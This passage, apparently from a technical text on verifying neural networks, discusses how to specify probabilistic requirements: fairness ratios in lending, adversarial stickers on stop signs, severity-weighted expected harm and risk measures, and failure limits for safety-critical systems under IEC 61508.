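A lender that wants similar approval rates for two groups needs a probabilistic property, because demographic parity compares two probabilities and no single applicant can violate it. The input distribution is part of the requirement, so the lender has to specify which people it covers. Suppose the network approves 30% of advantaged applicants and 200 of 1,000 disadvantaged applicants. The ratio of the rates is 0.67, which is below the usual minimum of 0.8. If 250 of the rejected disadvantaged applicants do not apply again, the network approves 200 of 750, and the ratio rises to 0.89. The lender now passes, although the network has not changed and nobody is better off. Measuring approval rates among all eligible people would avoid this, but the lender has less data about people who do not apply.

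An overall ratio can also hide a problem at one branch. Suppose a lender has ten branches of equal size, each approving 30% of advantaged applicants. Nine of them approve 26.7% of disadvantaged applicants and the tenth approves none. The overall ratio is 0.8, so the lender passes. Applying the limit to each branch separately would catch this, though small branches may have too few applicants for a reliable estimate.

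### A malicious sticker on a sign

If someone designs a sticker to make cars misread a stop sign, the requirement has to cover every possible sticker, because the attacker will not choose one at random.

These stickers fall outside the usual norm balls. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a sticker that covers 5% of the image can change about 7,500 colour values by their full range. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of such a change can reach 87, whereas the largest certified radius in the earlier table on randomized smoothing was 3. A network can therefore have a worst-case certificate for a norm ball and still be vulnerable to stickers. A suitable input set would contain every sticker pattern up to a stated size, at every position on the sign.

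Chance still plays a part, because the attacker can't control the distance, angle and light in which each car sees the sign. Let $S$ be the set of possible stickers, $V$ the distribution of viewing conditions and $c$ the correct label. The requirement is then

$$\forall s \in S:\quad P_{v \sim V}\big(f(\mathrm{view}(s, v)) \ne c\big) \le \theta ,$$

where $\mathrm{view}(s, v)$ is the image of the sign with sticker $s$ under conditions $v$. Random testing can bound the probability for one sticker. To cover all of them, the verifier needs a method that bounds whole sets of stickers, whereas testers who search for harmful ones can only refute the property.

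The overall probability of a misread sign stays small as long as such attacks are rare. But once an attacker has found a sticker that works, others can print copies, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones.

### When some violations do more harm

The thresholds so far count all violations equally. Suppose one driving network brakes for no reason once in 10,000 inputs, and another overlooks a pedestrian once in a million. If we count the needless braking as a harm of 1 and the overlooked pedestrian as 1,000, the expected harm per input is 0.0001 for the first network and 0.001 for the second. The second network's expected harm is ten times higher, although its violations are 100 times rarer.

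To take severity into account, let $h(x, f(x))$ be the harm that the network's output does on input $x$, with a value of zero if the output is acceptable. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[h(x, f(x))\big] = \int_X h(x, f(x))\, p(x)\, dx .$$

If every violation has a harm of 1, this is the violation probability.

The earlier example of a warehouse robot shows how much the harm weights matter. Readings close to people made up 1% of all readings but 85% of the violations. If a violation has a harm of 1 in an open aisle, 10 close to shelves and 10,000 close to people, the expected harm is about 0.1 per reading, and readings close to people contribute 99.99% of it.

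Webb and colleagues mention that the input distribution could reflect how damaging different violations are. When harm depends only on the input, testers can do this by multiplying the density $p(x)$ by $h(x)$ and normalizing. In the warehouse, 98% of the test readings would then come from close to people. The expected harm is the violation probability under the new distribution times the average of $h(x)$ under $p(x)$, which is 101.8 here. To show with 99% confidence that the expected harm is at most 1 per reading, testers need about 470 samples from the new distribution with no violations. They would need about 46,000 from the original one, because a single missed violation there could cause a harm of 10,000.

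This shortcut does not work if harm depends on the network's answer. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a speed limit sign, and testers can only learn which mistake the network makes by running it.

Expected harm also treats many small harms as equal to one large harm. Suppose one network causes a harm of 1 on one input in 1,000, and another causes a harm of 10,000 on one input in 10 million. Both have an expected harm of 0.001. Zhao lists several measures that focus on the worst outcomes, including conditional value-at-risk, which is the average harm over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Over the worst millionth of inputs, the average harm is 1 for the first network and 1,000 for the second. Alternatively, the engineer can set a separate threshold for each level of harm, without having to decide how many scratched shelves equal one injured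 person.

### Failure limits for whole systems

Safety standards use separate thresholds. Zhao cites the example of IEC 61508, the international standard on safety-related control systems, which sets limits according to how critical a system is. The limits come in different units. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, the usual measure is failures per unit of time. For a system that acts only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, it is the probability of failure per demand. Researchers who study self-driving cars have used deaths per mile and the rate at which a human has to take over.

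None of these is a violation probability per input. Suppose a network monitors a plant and takes ten readings per second, or about 315 million a year. Once a year, an emergency lasts ten seconds and produces 100 readings. If the network misses every emergency and makes no other errors, its violation probability is about 3 in 10 million per input, but its probability of failure per demand (here, per emergency) is 1. To compare the network with a limit per demand, testers have to sample whole emergencies and count each missed one as a failure.

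The rest of the system also affects how reliable the network has to be. Suppose a plant may fail to shut down in at most one emergency in 10,000, and either the network or a pressure switch can shut it down. If the switch fails in one emergency in 100 and the two fail independently, the network may also miss one in 100, and a few hundred simulated emergencies are enough to show that it meets this rate. But if half of the network's misses happen in fires that also disable the switch, the plant fails to shut down in about one emergency in 200, which is 50 times the limit.

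Zhao notes that two broader principles also guide what regulators accept, so meeting a numerical limit may not be enough. The first is that operators must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. If a shield could easily cover a known violating region, that region would still need attention even if the network is below its failure threshold. The second is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, which calls for comparing the two systems' failure probabilities. A worst-case proof for the network alone would not settle that comparison, because the old system may have been safer in other respects.

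IEC 61508 already recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, so statistical evidence is not new to safety assessment. Using it for a neural network requires an argument that connects the network's violation probability, including the uncertainty in the estimate, to a failure of the whole system. Zhao cites several attempts at this but considers a rigorous method an open research question, and calls for case studies that follow the argument from the network to the finished system.
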